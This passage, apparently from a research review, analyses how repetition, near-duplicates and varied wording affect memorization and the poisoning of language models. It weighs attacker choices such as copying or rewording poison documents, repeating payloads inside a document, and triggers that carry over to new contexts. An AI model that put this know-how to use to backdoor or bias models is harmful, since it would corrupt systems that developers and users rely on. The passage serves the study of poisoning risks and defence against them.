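The tasks also differ in how much the rest of the corpus interferes with them. A book passage consists of common words, and other documents keep training the model to continue those words differently. Ordinary documents almost never contain a rare trigger, so training on clean text might leave a backdoor mostly intact, as it did the sequences that Pythia memorized from a few occurrences. This is a conjecture, because Eichin and colleagues did not study backdoors. The protection can't be complete, because the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain their poisoned Pythia models on clean data.

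The experiments also differ in that most of the inserted texts in *Hubble* were exact copies, whereas the gibberish poisons were all different. Dilution may affect copies of one text more than it affects many different texts that share a trigger. Testing this would require an experiment that varies both the size of the corpus and the variety of the poison.

### From memorization to poisoning

The evidence on copies suggests an argument about poisoning:

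1. A model's memory of a text grows more than in proportion to the number of copies.
2. A backdoor is a memorized association between a trigger and a payload.
3. Therefore, one poisoned document with *n* copies is worth more than *n* different poisoned documents.

Wei and colleagues draw a similar but weaker connection, suggesting that methods for reducing memorization may also protect against poisoning because memorization and poisoning both depend on how a model learns from particular examples.

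The first premise is true over part of the range. According to the table, a book passage with 256 copies is certain to leave a trace in the 8-billion-parameter model. If the attacker spread the same 256 exposures over 64 passages, each would have four copies and be barely detectable. But once a model recites a text reliably, further copies add little, as the calculation with 200 copies showed.

The second premise holds for an attacker who wants the model to recite a specific false statement after a specific opening. In that case, the user's prompt contains the same words that came before the statement in training, and the prompted test measures this case.

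A trigger, by contrast, usually has to work in new documents, where it appears without any of its original context. The memorization results give little reason to expect that copies of one document would produce such a trigger. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced about half as many sequences when given 50 tokens of the original context instead of 450.

*Hubble* provides more direct evidence from invented biographies, each ending with a long random identifier. The models could reproduce the identifier when the prompt contained all the preceding text, but not when it contained only the person's name. Wei and colleagues also inserted some questions from WinoGrande, a test of which person or thing a pronoun refers to, into the training data in multiple-choice form. When they tested the models on the same questions in fill-in-the-blank form, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, even though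 repetition helped in the multiple-choice form.

They also trained two models on paraphrases, replacing the *n* copies of each biography with *n* different paraphrases that had the same personal details. This keeps the number of exposures fixed and changes only the variety of the wording, a comparison the poisoning experiments lack. The better method depended on the prompt. When the 8-billion-parameter model was given all of a biography except one detail and had to choose that detail from a list, exact copies gave 100% accuracy and paraphrases gave 89%. When it was given only the name, paraphrases gave higher accuracy at high values of *n*. A name without its biography is a reasonable stand-in for a trigger in an unfamiliar document, so this result favours varied wording.

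The advantage did not hold in every test. The 1-billion-parameter model that trained on paraphrases could not write out the personal details from the name alone. Paraphrases also failed for multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, where both models did no better than chance on the original wording. It is uncertain how far these results apply to poisoning, because a biography is a set of facts about one person, while a backdoor changes how a model behaves.

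Even if both premises were true, the argument would have another problem, because the first premise is about copies of a text and the second is about memory of an association. The 250 gibberish poisons were all different texts, but each exposed the model to the same association. If the effect depends on repeating the association, different documents work as well as copies, and the thousandfold figure from Kandpal and colleagues gives no reason to prefer copies.

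The conclusion also requires evidence that repeating the words around the trigger helps. Repetition helps with recitation because those words are part of the prompt or the text the model has to produce, but they are missing from an unfamiliar document.

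## Near-duplicates as fractions of a copy

Much of the repeated text on the web lies between the exact copies in *Hubble* and the 250 gibberish poisons. Counting exposures to near-duplicates requires knowing how much each adds to a model's memory of the original.

### Guessing what a model has seen

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied near-duplicates as a way to improve copyright traps, which are invented passages that publishers hide in their pages to check later whether a model was trained on those pages. Earlier traps needed up to 1,000 exact copies, which deduplication can easily remove, so Shilov and colleagues tried copies with small differences.

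Shilov and colleagues measured memorization with a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a text was in a model's training data. The guess depends on the model's loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each correct token. Training on a text lowers its loss, but some texts have a low loss simply because they are easy to predict. The researchers therefore divided the model's loss by the loss of a second model that had not trained on the traps. A low ratio suggests that the first model trained on them.

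The score for these guesses is the AUC (area under the curve), where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The *Hubble* table gives the same kind of score as a percentage.

Shilov and colleagues generated 100 traps of 100 tokens each and inserted each one ten times into a public-domain book. They then trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model CroissantLLM on the 100 books. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90. When they kept one original and changed four tokens in each of the other nine copies, the AUC was 0.87. With 32 tokens changed, it was 0.68, still above the 0.59 from a single copy.

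The nine altered copies therefore raised the AUC by 90% as much as nine exact copies did. Each extra copy adds less as the AUC approaches its maximum of 1, so this doesn't mean that each altered copy is worth 90% of an exact one.

### From AUC to copies

In the final version of the study, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) solved this problem by converting the AUC into a number of copies. They continued the pretraining of four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters (GPT-Neo, Gemma, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2) on books that contained invented passages. In one series of runs, they inserted between one and ten exact copies of each passage and recorded the AUC for each number. In another, they inserted one original and nine near-duplicates, then looked up how many exact copies would have given the same AUC.

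If that number is *ν* and the set has *n* texts, the exact-duplicate equivalent of one near-duplicate is

*ρ* = (*ν* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

In one run with ten tokens changed, the set of one original and nine near-duplicates had the same AUC as 6.36 exact copies. Subtracting the original from both counts leaves nine near-duplicates worth 5.36 copies, or about 0.60 of a copy each. The average over five runs was 0.65.

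The table gives such averages for GPT-Neo. The last column is 1 + 9*ρ*.

| Tokens changed, out of 100 | AUC | *ρ* | Value of the set of ten, in exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 | 1 |

The other models gave similar results. With 10 tokens changed, *ρ* ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 across the four models, and with 50 changed, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. Raising the learning rate made GPT-Neo memorize much more but hardly affected *ρ*.

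Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory because the model seems to assemble a passage from overlapping fragments. When they inserted a random token after every 20 tokens of the passage, *ρ* was 0.83. When they scattered the same 20-token pieces separately through the training data, *ρ* was only 0.48, so the model must have learned some of the links between pieces despite the inserted tokens. Moving pieces around lowered *ρ* more than the insertions did, to about 0.53 when 10% of all pairs of tokens were in the wrong order.

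### Adding up the fractions

One can use these values to add up unequal exposures. One original and nine near-duplicates that each count as 0.8 of a copy amount to 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 exact copies. By the same arithmetic, an original page and 249 versions of it with a tenth of the tokens changed would count as about 163 copies.

The second sum is much less reliable than the first, because every set in the experiment had ten texts. The value of *ρ* is an average over nine near-duplicates, and nobody has checked whether the two-hundredth near-duplicate adds as much as the second.

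Both sums also apply only to memory of the original. Two versions that each differ from the original in ten random places differ from each other in about 19, so according to the table, each would add less than half a copy to memory of the other. A set of poisoned documents may contain only versions and no original.

The effect of spacing is also uncertain. The books had 8.8 million tokens in total, so the ten texts in a set were never far apart in training. In the larger *Hubble* corpus, a passage with 16 copies appeared about once every 31 billion tokens. Shilov and colleagues did not test whether a model would lose the faint trace of a near-duplicate sooner than that of an exact copy over such a gap.

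A membership test can also detect memories that are too weak for the model to recite. Shilov and colleagues gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared its continuation with the real one using BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.175 after ten exact copies, 0.108 when the near-duplicates had ten tokens changed, and 0.062 when they had 50 changed, the same as after a single copy. So near-duplicates with half their tokens changed left a trace that the membership test could detect, but they did not measurably help the model continue the passage. Even ten exact copies led to a perfect continuation for only four passages in 100.

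### Shared wording and shared meaning

The replacement tokens in the table were plausible in context, so the near-duplicates still read fairly naturally. Shilov and colleagues also tried random replacements, which garble the meaning. With ten tokens changed, using random replacements instead of plausible ones lowered *ρ* from 0.65 to 0.54. Using fifteen plausible replacements lowered it slightly more, to 0.52. The amount of shared wording therefore mattered more than whether the altered passage made sense. The results were also much the same when the original passage was nonsense.

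In a stronger test, Shilov and colleagues had three chatbots each write nine paraphrases of every passage, then trained GPT-Neo on the original and one chatbot's nine paraphrases. Llama 3 8B's paraphrases were worth 0.13 of a copy each, Mistral 7B's 0.21 and GPT-4o's 0.34. The chatbots whose paraphrases were worth more also kept more of the original wording. On average, Llama's paraphrases kept about 8 of the original's 97 four-token sequences, Mistral's about 16 and GPT-4o's about 29. Passages with 15 random replacements were worth 0.43 of a copy, more than any of the paraphrases.

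Shared wording may not fully explain how much a near-duplicate counts. Passages with 25 random replacements kept 33 of the original's four-token sequences, slightly more than the 29 kept by GPT-4o's paraphrases, but each counted as only 0.29 of an exact copy, compared with 0.34 for a paraphrase. The difference could come from the paraphrases' shared meaning, or from longer unbroken stretches of the original, since the paraphrases varied widely in how much they kept. Shilov and colleagues add that meaning might matter more in larger models trained from scratch.

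Lightly edited text can add nearly as much to memorization as exact copies, but paraphrases add less. An original with nine GPT-4o paraphrases produced only about as much memorization as four exact copies, and an original with nine Llama paraphrases only about as much as two. Imperial College London's announcement of the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), omits this distinction and says that modified or reworded text can add nearly as much as exact copies.

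An attacker who wants a model to recite a particular text would therefore gain little from paraphrasing it. Paraphrases may still help teach a behaviour, because *ρ* measures memory of one passage. The gibberish poisons used by Souly and colleagues would have had a *ρ* close to zero for one another, yet together they created a backdoor.

### Near-duplicates in real corpora

Shilov and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 passages of 100 tokens that each appeared about 1,000 times, and measured edit distance, the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one passage into another. On average, each passage had about 3,000 near-duplicates within ten edits and more than 20,000 within 50. They extrapolated these counts from a scan of 5% of the corpus.

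Many of the near-duplicates came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details. Others were software licences with different formatting. They survived deduplication because removing near-identical documents leaves passages shared by documents that otherwise differ.

To check that natural near-duplicates behave like artificial ones, Shilov and colleagues trained GPT-Neo on natural near-duplicates from SlimPajama. Those within ten edits of the original were each worth 0.71 of an exact copy, and those 41 to 50 edits away were worth 0.32. At 0.71 each, the 3,000 closest near-duplicates of a typical passage in the sample would be worth about 2,100 copies, twice the number of its exact copies. This estimate again extrapolates *ρ* far beyond sets of ten.

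Shilov and colleagues deliberately chose an unusual sample because they expected random passages to have few near-duplicates. But more than 700,000 passages in SlimPajama appear at least 1,000 times, so the sample represents a large group. In the first version of the study, they searched The Pile for near-duplicates of passages that appeared between 32 and 1,024 times. Almost 30% of these passages had at least one near-duplicate that differed in no more than four tokens, and 10% had more of these near-duplicates than exact copies.

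Carlini and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues counted only exact copies in existing corpora, so their results probably overstate what a given number of copies can do. A passage with 100 exact copies may have had the effect of 200 because of its near-duplicates. The steepness of their curves may still be about right. In SlimPajama, near-duplicates doubled the total at an edit distance of 8 for passages with 100 copies, 5 for those with 1,000 and 11 for those with 10,000. If near-duplicates multiply every count by roughly the same factor, a tenfold increase in exact copies is still a tenfold increase overall. *Hubble* largely avoids the problem because it controlled the number of copies.

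Counts of exact and approximate duplicates also help predict memorization. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that these duplicates account for most of the memorization in datasets with a lot of duplication.

### News that follows a script

Near-duplicates can also carry a message that someone wants to spread. China's government sends newspapers scripts for some of their articles, so many outlets publish much the same text. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 such articles and 199,000 more from an app that promotes official content. They then searched for matching text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus whose developers had already removed duplicates.

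Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread beyond those sites.

A match required substantial overlap in five-word sequences, and human checkers judged that at least 86% of pairs just above the threshold involved copying. Most matching documents shared only sections with the official text rather than reprinting whole articles, often on pages that combined several items. This resembles the case of the same comment appearing under a thousand articles.

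Commercial models had apparently trained on similar text. Waight and colleagues chose 20-word phrases typical of the official articles and gave several models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many copies the training data contained or whether the text changed the models' answers to political questions.

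To test for a causal effect, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, separately on scripted articles, on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and on other Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects.

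Training on scripted news can shift a model's answers. But Llama was trained on the articles at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, and in a concentrated dose. Waight and colleagues caution that they don't know how closely this resembles the training of commercial models. For those models, they had to compare answers across languages. For example, 75% of the time, human judges rated GPT-3.5's answers about China as more favourable when the question was in Chinese. Scripted news could produce that gap, but so could other Chinese writing that favours the government.

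The experiment also can't show whether repeated wording made the scripted articles more effective, because the unscripted ones may have differed in how strongly they praised the government. Waight and colleagues suggest that consistent phrasing makes such material easier for a model to learn, but they did not train a model on the same message in more varied words.

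## Repeated wording and varied wording in teaching a behaviour

An attacker who wants to change how a model behaves, rather than what it can recite, has a reason to prefer varied text. The argument mirrors the one that favoured copies:

1. A backdoor has to work in contexts that the poison doesn't contain.
2. A model is more likely to apply something in new contexts if it learned it from varied text.
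3. Therefore, *n* different poisoned documents are worth more than *n* copies of one document.

Nearly every useful backdoor has to work in new contexts, because users write their own prompts, but some of those contexts resemble the poisoned documents much more than others do. The gibberish trigger had to work after text on any subject. An attacker who wants a model to recommend one car maker over another only has to influence a narrow range of questions, and a few dozen documents could include close matches for most of them. Varied wording helps the attacker less as users' prompts become more similar to the poisoned documents.

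Testing the second premise requires two models that get the same amount of training on the same message, one in repeated wording and one in varied wording. Most experiments of this kind teach facts rather than behaviours, but they are still informative if a person's name can stand in for a trigger, as with the *Hubble* biographies.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained small models only on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. Software picked the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as which company they worked for, and tested them on the same questions about the other half, which the models could answer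 only from what they had learned from the biographies.

In the simplest version, each person had one biography, and all the biographies gave the facts in the same order. A model with 124 million parameters was trained on this dataset for 540 passes. It learned to predict the start of each fact from the preceding text with over 99% accuracy, but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes.

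When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. The other training settings stayed the same, so the five versions presumably shared the exposures that the single biography had received, about 108 each instead of 540. Other versions of the dataset show how much each kind of variation contributed:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
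|---|---|
| One, with sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, differing only in wording | 41% |
| Five, differing only in sentence order | 70% |
| Five, differing in wording and order | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing the words. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. After training on single biographies, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the model reached the words just before the employer's name. After training on five varied biographies, a classifier could identify it almost every time as soon as the model had read the person's name. Apparently, the first model had linked the employer to everything before it, including the birth date and the university,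 whereas the second had linked it to the person's name.

A model that learns a backdoor from one repeated document could have the same fault, tying the payload to the whole document rather than to the trigger. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies and also treats varied wording as essential for a model to learn facts and not just texts.

Two other results suggest that the variety can come from other training data rather than from the poison. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, although each person had only one biography. Including several varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had just one. A web corpus contains many varied texts and many questions with answers, so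 a model trained on it may learn more from a single repeated document than a model that has seen only uniform biographies.

### Copies and paraphrases in pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, compared exact copies with paraphrases in ordinary pretraining data. They resumed training OLMo, a predecessor of *Olmo 3*, from several saved versions and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either in identical words or in a new paraphrase each time. Training then continued on ordinary text alone until step 2,000.

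Chang and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave the correct phrase at the end of three kinds of sentence. Some sentences came directly from the passage, some were rewordings, and some required the model to combine several statements. Training on copies of the passage raised this probability more than training on paraphrases did for all three kinds. The argument for variety implies the opposite result for the rewordings and combinations. But the gain from copies faded faster, and by step 2,000 both methods had reached a similar level.

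If *R*(*t*) is the share of the gain that remains *t* steps after its peak, the rate of forgetting *a* is given by

*R*(*t*₁) − *R*(*t*₂) ≈ *a* log(*t*₂/*t*₁).

With base-10 logarithms, *a* = 0.25 means that a quarter of the original gain disappears each time *t* grows tenfold. The table gives *a* for the 7-billion-parameter model after different amounts of pretraining.

| Test sentence | 170 billion tokens: copies / paraphrases | 500 billion tokens: copies / paraphrases | 1.5 trillion tokens: copies / paraphrases |
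|---|---|---|---|
| From the passage | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.18 |
| Reworded | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Combining statements | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.19 |

The model forgot copies faster in seven of the nine comparisons. But the differences are modest, and in the most thoroughly trained version one disappears and another reverses. If training had continued, paraphrases would probably have become more effective than copies in the two earlier versions. Within the period Chang and colleagues measured, ten copies ended up about as effective as ten paraphrases, a very different result from the jump from 9.7% to 96.6%.

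### Batch size

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, attribute this disagreement to batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of about 49,000 tokens, while Chang and colleagues used batches of about 4.2 million.

Lee and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo 2 models on papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that were new to the models. They put the documents into 100 consecutive batches and filled the rest of each batch with ordinary text. They trained some models on the original documents every time and cycled others through the originals and nine paraphrases.

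With small batches of 64 sequences, repeating the original documents improved the 7-billion-parameter model's inferences from them for about 20 exposures. Performance then fell sharply because the model overfitted to their exact wording. With paraphrases, it kept improving until about the 40th exposure. Larger batches contain more ordinary text, which also seems to prevent overfitting. With 256 sequences per batch, repetition worked nearly as well as paraphrasing for inferences. For facts stated in the documents, it worked better than paraphrasing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

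The batches in *Olmo 3* hold 4 million tokens, so poisoned documents in a modern pretraining corpus should behave more like the invented passages of Chang and colleagues than like the biographies. On this evidence, an attacker would gain little from rewording a document instead of copying it.

Lee and colleagues then went beyond rewording. They had a language model turn each document into a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers, which explained the same material in a different way or setting. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions after they resumed OLMo 2's original pretraining for 100 steps, with 1,024 sequences per batch and the same number of tokens about the documents in every run.

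| Text about the documents | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and new kinds of text | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New kinds of text only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases made almost no difference compared with repetition, but the new kinds of text raised accuracy on inferences by about nine points. These new texts contained the target phrases less often than the originals or the paraphrases did, so they didn't raise accuracy by giving away the answers. The benefit was small in the 1-billion-parameter model and grew with model size.

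The experiment covered only 36 documents, and the models saw them at every step, which is far more concentrated than a typical poison. But if the result carries over, the number of distinct documents *D* is too crude a measure of variety. Poisoning with 250 paraphrases of one page may work hardly better than with 250 copies, while 250 pages that make the same point in different ways could be considerably more effective. A deduplication program would count both the paraphrases and the different pages as 250 distinct documents.

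### Examples of the right form

Variety may also help only if it includes the kind of task the model will face. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), researchers taught models a set of facts as plain statements, then tested whether the models could produce 300 of the facts in formats not seen in training, such as a list.

When all the training facts were plain statements, the models never produced the right answer in a list. The researchers then rewrote 5% of the facts in five forms that request the fact instead of stating it. None of the rewritten facts were among the 300 in the test. Accuracy on the list test rose to 38.1%, and to 74.4% when 20% of the facts were in these forms. When they instead paraphrased 5% of the facts as statements, accuracy was only 0.3%.

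These runs added no variety to the 300 test facts themselves. The models had learned from other facts how to retrieve a fact on request, then applied this to facts they knew only as statements. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar result when they mixed questions into pretraining. Post-training teaches a chatbot to answer many kinds of requests, so an attacker may not need to supply examples of answered requests.

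The best form for teaching a behaviour is less clear, because statements of the rule worked far better than demonstrations for the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned.

### Variety and later training

An attack on pretraining also has to survive later training. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on a sequence of invented facts. They taught each fact either as the same statement in two formats or through 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

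A lenient grade required only that the model mention the relevant fact, while a strict grade required the right conclusion. Models trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on the lenient grade than on the strict one, so they could often state a fact without being able to use it. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Training for longer on the repeated statements did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact. A set of 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or restate the fact reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so narrowing the gap didn't require examples of the fact in use.

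After learning 20 facts from repeated statements, the 4-billion-parameter model answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 correctly. When it learned all 20 from varied examples, it answered 46%. This looks like strong evidence that variety makes learning last. But O'Neill and colleagues also varied the training for one original fact separately from the training for ten later ones:

| How the model learned the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
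|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The percentages are strict accuracy on questions about the original fact. Only the form of the later training had a clear effect. Averaged over both columns, varied examples of the original fact changed accuracy by −2.4 points (95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1), so they may have had no effect. The repeated statements apparently lowered accuracy by making the model worse at using other facts.

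In a pretraining corpus, varied text follows a poison whatever the attacker does, which corresponds to the right-hand column. In that column, a fact lasted about as well after repetition as after varied training. Varied examples did help the models use a fact in new contexts. The comparison with pretraining is loose, since fine-tuning on one fact at a time is much more disruptive than ordinary pretraining.

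### Sixteen exposures, divided two ways

None of these experiments varied the number of distinct texts at a large scale while holding exposures fixed. A search-engine experiment in *Octen-WebGR* (2026) came closer. It used language models that answer a search query with an identifier for a web page, trained on pairs of queries and correct pages. To retrieve a page reliably, the model must give the same identifier in response to many different queries, just as a backdoor must produce the same payload after many different prompts.

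The developers took 3.8 million pages with at least 16 queries each and gave every page 16 exposures. In one run, each page had two queries that appeared eight times each, and in the other it had 16 queries that appeared once each. In the notation used for poisons, *E* was 16 in both runs, and *D* was 2 in the first and 16 in the second. The developers then tested the models on 2,597 new queries for the same pages.

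Before this training, the model ranked the correct page first for 12.0% of the new queries. Training on the two repeated queries raised this to 18.6%, and training on the 16 different ones raised it to 30.6%. For the same number of exposures, the improvement was almost three times as large when the wording varied.

About 77% of the new queries resembled one of the page's 16 training queries, and varied wording raised accuracy on these by 13.5 points. On the rest, it raised accuracy from 6.8% to 14.0%. Varied wording therefore helped partly because more of the test queries resembled training queries. This supports the idea that an attacker with a narrow range of prompts in mind needs fewer documents.

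Extra repetition could even make the models worse at new queries. In a related series of runs, the developers gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model two queries per page and increased the total exposures to each pair from 2 to 16. After 16 exposures, the model ranked the right page first for 67.4% of those training queries, but its accuracy on new queries had fallen from 17.9% to 14.5%, barely above the 13.7% it had started with.

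This is strong evidence for the second premise, with some limits. The models had to tell tens of millions of pages apart, so remembering a narrow association between two queries and one page worked well during training. A backdoor with one trigger and one payload is a much simpler pattern. The experiment also used search queries of only a few words, while a document surrounds the same message with more varied text.

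### Beliefs from synthetic documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models to accept false claims, which is closer to what a poisoner might want. For each claim, they had a language model write documents set in a world where the claim was true, then fine-tuned another model on them. The dataset usually contained 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.

One series of runs kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description of the false world. The variety of prompts had little effect on how the model answered direct questions about the claim, but it mattered much more in tests of whether the claim had become part of the model's wider picture of the world. As in the work of Lee and colleagues, the important difference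 was between paraphrases and documents of different kinds.

In another series, Slocum and colleagues varied the number of distinct documents but kept the number of training steps fixed, so training on a smaller dataset ran for more epochs. With 2,000 documents instead of 40,000, the model saw each one about 20 times. Using far fewer distinct documents did not weaken the model's belief in the more plausible false claims, but it did weaken belief in the least plausible ones. For one of these, the model's score for endorsing the claim in open-ended answers was 80% with 40,000 documents and 50% with 2,000.

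When models saw each document only once, beliefs usually began to form somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Repeating 2,000 documents 20 times was enough for models to believe plausible claims, so repetition can replace a lot of variety in this range. But 2,000 documents is still a varied set, and the experiment doesn't show whether repeating a single page would be enough.

The results also suggest that variety matters more when the material is harder to learn. A model may need only a few sources to learn a claim that is consistent with its training data, but many different ones to learn a claim that conflicts with most of that data. A rare trigger conflicts with very little in the corpus, so teaching it might require less variety than teaching a false claim about a familiar subject. No one seems to have tested this prediction.

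These models were fine-tuned in batches of eight documents, the setting where Lee and colleagues found repetition most harmful. Using fewer documents might be less harmful in pretraining, where batches are much larger.

### Repetition inside ten poisoned examples

An attacker can also repeat part of the message within each document. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied this by fine-tuning 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and trained for six epochs. The attack targeted a type of task, such as writing a poem from a title, rather than using a special trigger. The payload was a mention of something the attacker had chosen, such as Guatemala.

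When each poisoned example mentioned the chosen word five times instead of once, the average attack success rate rose from 26.0% to 57.7%. The number of distinct documents (*D*) and the number of epochs (*E*) stayed the same, so neither can explain the increase, and a count of documents doesn't measure repetition within each one.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues counted an output as a success if it contained the word at least once. A model that has learned to mention Guatemala five times has five chances to succeed. If these were independent, a success rate of only 16% on each would give an overall rate of 57.7%, because 1 − (1 − 0.16)<sup>5</sup> is about 0.58. The repeated mentions may therefore have taught the model to make more attempts at the word in each output, rather than strengthened the link between the task and the word.

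They also varied the payload. In some runs, every poisoned example contained the same word, and in others each contained some member of a category, such as a year. With five mentions per example, the results depended heavily on the category:

| Payload | Same word in every example | Any member of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 64.5% | 77.9% |
| Person's name | 50.4% | 12.7% |

The poisoned examples for years contained only seven different years, but the models produced an average of 39, and 82% of the years they produced had never appeared in the poison. The models had learned a rule about years, but with names they mostly repeated two or three that they had seen. A category run succeeded if the output matched any item on a list, which makes the columns hard to compare exactly. However, this should have made the category runs easier, so it can't explain why names did so badly.

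Variation in the poison helps a model generalize only if the model can learn what the examples have in common. Different wordings around a fixed trigger should allow this, since the trigger stays the same in every example. Varying the trigger or the payload as well could weaken the attack.

These percentages may not apply to pretraining, because they come from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. When Sun and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, as developers do in pretraining, the average success rate dropped from 43.1% to 4.7%.

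### Forty texts, thousands of exposures

The best evidence that repetition can work in pretraining comes from models that Graf and colleagues trained on comments favouring one company over another. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 questions with answers and used 40 as poison and 20 as the test.

Graf and colleagues report poisoning rates, not exposures, but the earlier estimate of exposures for their largest model can be extended to every run. The average question and answer had 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so the 40 pairs together had about 2,000 tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. If a fraction *r* of the training tokens was poison and the model had *N* parameters, it saw each pair about

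40*rN* / 2,000 = *rN* / 50 times.

Graf and colleagues don't state that they repeated the pairs unchanged, but 40 pairs could not have filled even the smallest budget otherwise. The table lists all 15 of their main runs in order of estimated exposures. Each shift is how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned model favoured the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did.

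| Exposures per pair (estimate) | Model size | Poisoning rate | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65M | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 150M | 0.001% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 52 | 260M | 0.001% | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 130 | 65M | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 140 | 709M | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 260 | 1.3B | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 150M | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 520 | 260M | 0.01% | 15.1 | 2.9 |
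| 1,300 | 65M | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1,400 | 709M | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 2,600 | 1.3B | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 3,000 | 150M | 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 5,200 | 260M | 0.1% | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 14,000 | 709M | 0.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 26,000 | 1.3B | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

After pretraining, the shift closely follows the number of exposures, regardless of model size or poisoning rate. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points after 130 exposures, and a model 11 times as large, with a tenth of the poisoning rate, shifted by 11.1 after 140. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the data, and these results agree with that finding and extend it to repeated texts. The clearest exception is that the shift was 11.2 points at 260 exposures but 16.0 at 300.

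Each tenfold increase in exposures, from 13 to 1,300, added about eight points. The model's preferences on questions outside the poison kept shifting as it trained on the same 40 texts repeatedly, so the copies taught it something beyond their own wording. This rules out the strongest version of the argument for variety, in which a poisoner must supply a new document for every exposure.

It is still unclear whether one text would have been enough, because the 40 pairs were themselves varied. The new questions were also on the same narrow subject, and some may not have been new. For each pair of companies, an appendix describes 20 pieces of content that can each be put into three formats, which would also make 60. If the 60 pairs were made this way, the test could have included content the model had already seen in another format.

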